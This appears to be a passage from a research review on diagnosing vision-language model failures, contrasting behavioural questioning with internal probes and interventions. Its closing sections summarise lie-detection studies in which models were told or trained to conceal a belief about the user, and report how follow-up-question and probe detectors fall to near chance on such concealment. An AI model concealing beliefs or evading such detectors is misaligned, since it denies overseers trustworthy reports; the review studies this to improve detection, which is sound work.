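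For questions about named objects, internal and behavioural evidence agree better. If a system gives an actor's birth year only when the question includes the actor's name, the natural diagnosis is that the system has stored the fact but fails to retrieve it when given a photograph of the actor. Patching experiments by Venhoff and colleagues support this diagnosis for some models.

### Arrows in diagrams

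Arrows are a good test case because VLMs are poor at reading them. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, drew simple diagrams of five labelled shapes joined by arrows and asked Qwen3-VL-8B about eleven properties. The model did well at naming the colours of arrows (80.6% correct) and counting them (83.8%), but scored close to the 50% expected from guessing when asked which way an arrow pointed (53.9%) or whether a path led from one shape to another (55.9%). From these answers, one would conclude that the model can't see which way arrows point.

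Linear probes could still decode both properties from the model's hidden states. For most properties, probe accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that name the shapes. The language model seems to gather the relevant visual information once the question has specified what to look for, so a probe of the encoder alone could easily miss it.

For paths, however, the probes were only slightly better than chance. Yoshida and colleagues also counted a property as readable if the accuracy at a position exceeded 1 divided by the number of possible answers. With many positions to choose from, some will pass this threshold by luck. The signal for paths may therefore be too weak to explain much.

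To test whether the model uses the information that probes can read from its hidden states, Yoshida and colleagues replaced the states at the most readable positions with an average state, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing random positions. For the shape of a node, late in the encoder, accuracy fell 55.7 points further than with random positions. For the colour of an arrow, it fell 32.9 points further. We can learn little from the test about direction and paths, because the model's accuracy on them was already close to chance and could barely fall. We therefore know that the model uses the readable information for several properties it answers well, but we do not yet know whether it could use the direction of an arrow.

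The problem also occurs on flowcharts, which have text labels and more conventional layouts than the artificial diagrams. Qwen3-VL-8B scored exactly 50% on both direction and paths, although the probes could again decode both.

### Two ways to fail at comparing pictures

In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang found two failures behind similar wrong answers. In one task, two pictures contain the same four squiggles in different positions, and the model has to match a marked squiggle to its copy. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe that read only the hidden state at the answer position was right 64% of the time. Most of the gap remained after Zhang corrected for the model's preference for certain letters.

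The probe read a signal that the model did not use to answer, so the probe's result does not show that the model had found the answer and failed to report it. When Zhang removed this signal from the hidden state, or made it two or four times as strong, accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. The layer was able to affect the output, because pushing the state directly towards another letter did change some answers.

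The other task was to match parts of different objects of the same kind. The model was right 43.8% of the time, and a probe at the answer position did no better. Comparing the hidden states of the image patches at the relevant points was 16.3 points more accurate. The information was present at the image positions but never reached the position where the model forms its answer.

Zhang argues that each failure needs its own remedy, and tested one for the second failure. The model compares pictures largely through 32 attention heads, small components that carry information from one position to another. Training only these heads, about 0.02% of the model's weights, raised accuracy on new pairs from 43.0% to 71.2%. Training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so locating the specific heads added only 3.5 points. Spreading a similar number of adjustable weights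 over all layers, without targeting the fault, raised accuracy further, to 79.2%.

### Differences that no question can reveal

Even in principle, questions can't reveal every internal difference between systems. Two systems could give the same replies, with the same probabilities, to every possible input, even though one represents the pig's fifth leg and discards it while the other never represents it. Any transcript would then be equally likely to come from either system, so no series of questions could tell them apart, even if the questioner chose each question based on earlier replies.

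Even when the systems do behave differently, the number of questions limits how many hypotheses the diagnosis can separate. There are at most 2ⁿ patterns of n yes/no answers, so n questions can separate at most 2ⁿ hypotheses. If exactly one of seven possible sources is at fault, finding it takes at least three questions. If any combination of the seven may be at fault, there are 127 possibilities, and telling them apart takes at least seven questions.

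Unreliable replies raise the number of questions needed. If each yes/no reply has a 10% chance of being wrong, it carries at most 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. Identifying one of 127 equally likely possibilities takes about 7 bits, so about 14 questions would be needed even if they were perfectly chosen. A reply in the form of a box or free text can carry more than one bit, which is one reason to prefer questions that ask for these over yes/no questions.

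A user may reply that what happens inside a system doesn't matter, because two systems that behave identically in every situation make the same mistakes and deserve the same trust. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) mention a similar argument in *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study of lie detection. They write that, from the standpoint of risk, the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, regardless of what a model believes.

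The argument is sound as long as the system stays the same, but repair and retraining change it. Two systems that behave identically before a change may behave differently afterwards. For example, training the language model to rely more on its visual input could correct the system that represents the fifth leg, but would not help one whose encoder never passes the leg on. A developer therefore has a reason to care about the difference, even though no user could detect it.

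It is much less clear how often this happens in practice. *Mirage Probes* suggests one possible case, in which models answer questions about missing pictures either from the text alone or by forming a false internal picture. Cleaning the training text might help with the first problem but not the second. This hypothesis has not yet been tested causally. Zhang's two failures are better established, but they arose on different tasks, so an investigator could have told them apart by asking about exact copies and about similar parts.

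To behave identically on every input, the two pig systems would also have to draw the same boxes, respond the same way to a larger crop, and change their answers at the same level of blur. Real systems with such different faults probably disagree on some input. The more pressing difficulty is finding that input with a limited number of questions.

### Limits of looking inside

The squiggle experiment shows that a successful probe is weak evidence on its own, because the model may not use the information the probe detects when it answers. A failed probe is also weak evidence. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form or spreads over several positions.

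Probes can also learn shortcuts. In early trials, Yoshida and colleagues' probes reached near-perfect accuracy at some positions by detecting any colour in the patch, without identifying the shape. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams without the shape, which the probe had to recognise as a separate case. A probe that distinguishes five-legged pigs from normal ones might similarly be detecting traces of image editing.

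Many probes get their labels from behavioural tests, so they can't independently check those tests. Vo and colleagues trained their probes to predict the outcomes of their question tests. *Mirage Probes* labelled a reply as not based on the image if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the picture. This label can be wrong, because a model that has looked carefully at a normal pig will say it has four legs, just as it might without the picture. On pairs of nearly identical questions, linear probes of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted these labels with 72% accuracy for radiology and 57–58% for two other benchmarks, where guessing would give 50%. It is hard to tell how much of the error comes from the labels and how much from the probes.

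Interventions also have problems, because they can push a model into states it would never reach normally. When Zhang blocked the heads that compare pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on a sample of the squiggle task fell by 17.4 points. But in about half of the cases, the size of the hidden states went outside its usual range, and in the others accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. Spreading the same amount of attention evenly over the first picture avoided most of this disturbance and still lowered accuracy by about 17 points. Zhang could still support the conclusion, but only after checking for the side effect and finding a gentler intervention.

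The greatest obstacle for most people is having only black-box access to the system. They can study an open model instead, but a similar wrong answer from another model may have a different cause. Results can also vary with model size. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, the visual answer beat the familiar one in the final layer on 58% of colour questions in an 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 model and 87% in a 26-billion-parameter one. Findings from small models may therefore exaggerate how often larger ones leave visual evidence unused.

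### Questions and probes side by side

Researchers have directly compared follow-up questions with internal probes as ways to detect lies in text-only models. Visual errors differ from lies, since a model that answers "four" about the pig usually has no instruction or incentive to hide the right count. The comparison is still useful because it tests whether looking inside a model can work when questioning it fails.

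Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, defined a lie as a wrong answer to a question that the model answers correctly under normal conditions. After a suspected lie, they asked a fixed set of 48 unrelated yes/no questions, such as "Is Venezuela located in Asia?" or a request to pick randomly between yes and no. They asked each question separately, starting from the same point in the conversation, so that the replies couldn't influence one another. A simple classifier then estimated from the replies whether the model had lied.

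The detector's area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that it gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance. When trained only on lies that researchers had told GPT-3.5 to tell, the detector had an AUC close to 1 on new topics and 0.76 in role-played situations such as sales, where the model had an incentive to lie but no instruction to. Its AUC was only 0.42 when a user's suggestion had led the model to a wrong answer. It also tended not to flag false answers that Pacchiardi and colleagues had substituted for a truthful model's correct ones. The detector therefore seems to detect a tendency to lie, so it would be of little use for finding honest mistakes.

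Cooney and colleagues tested the method again in 2026, alongside two kinds of internal probe. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked the models' written reasoning for signs that they held the belief. The question-based detector now used the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", so it needed more than black-box access. The table shows median balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance.

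| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Looking inside the model gave no great advantage. The best of the three methods combines both approaches: it asks a follow-up question, then reads the hidden state behind the reply instead of trusting the reply itself. Balanced accuracy depends on the threshold for calling something a lie. By AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, the probes did somewhat better, at 0.75 each against 0.62 for the unrelated questions.

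Training is not the only reason for the drop. When Cooney and colleagues instructed models to hide a belief about the user's gender, without training them to do so, the unrelated questions and the probe trained on statements already performed close to chance. Only the "did you lie?" probe still worked well, scoring 0.85, so training probably did make the concealment harder for that probe to detect. Another detector used a separate model to read the written reasoning and scored 0.82 on the trained models. That score overstates how well it works, because Cooney and colleagues had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.
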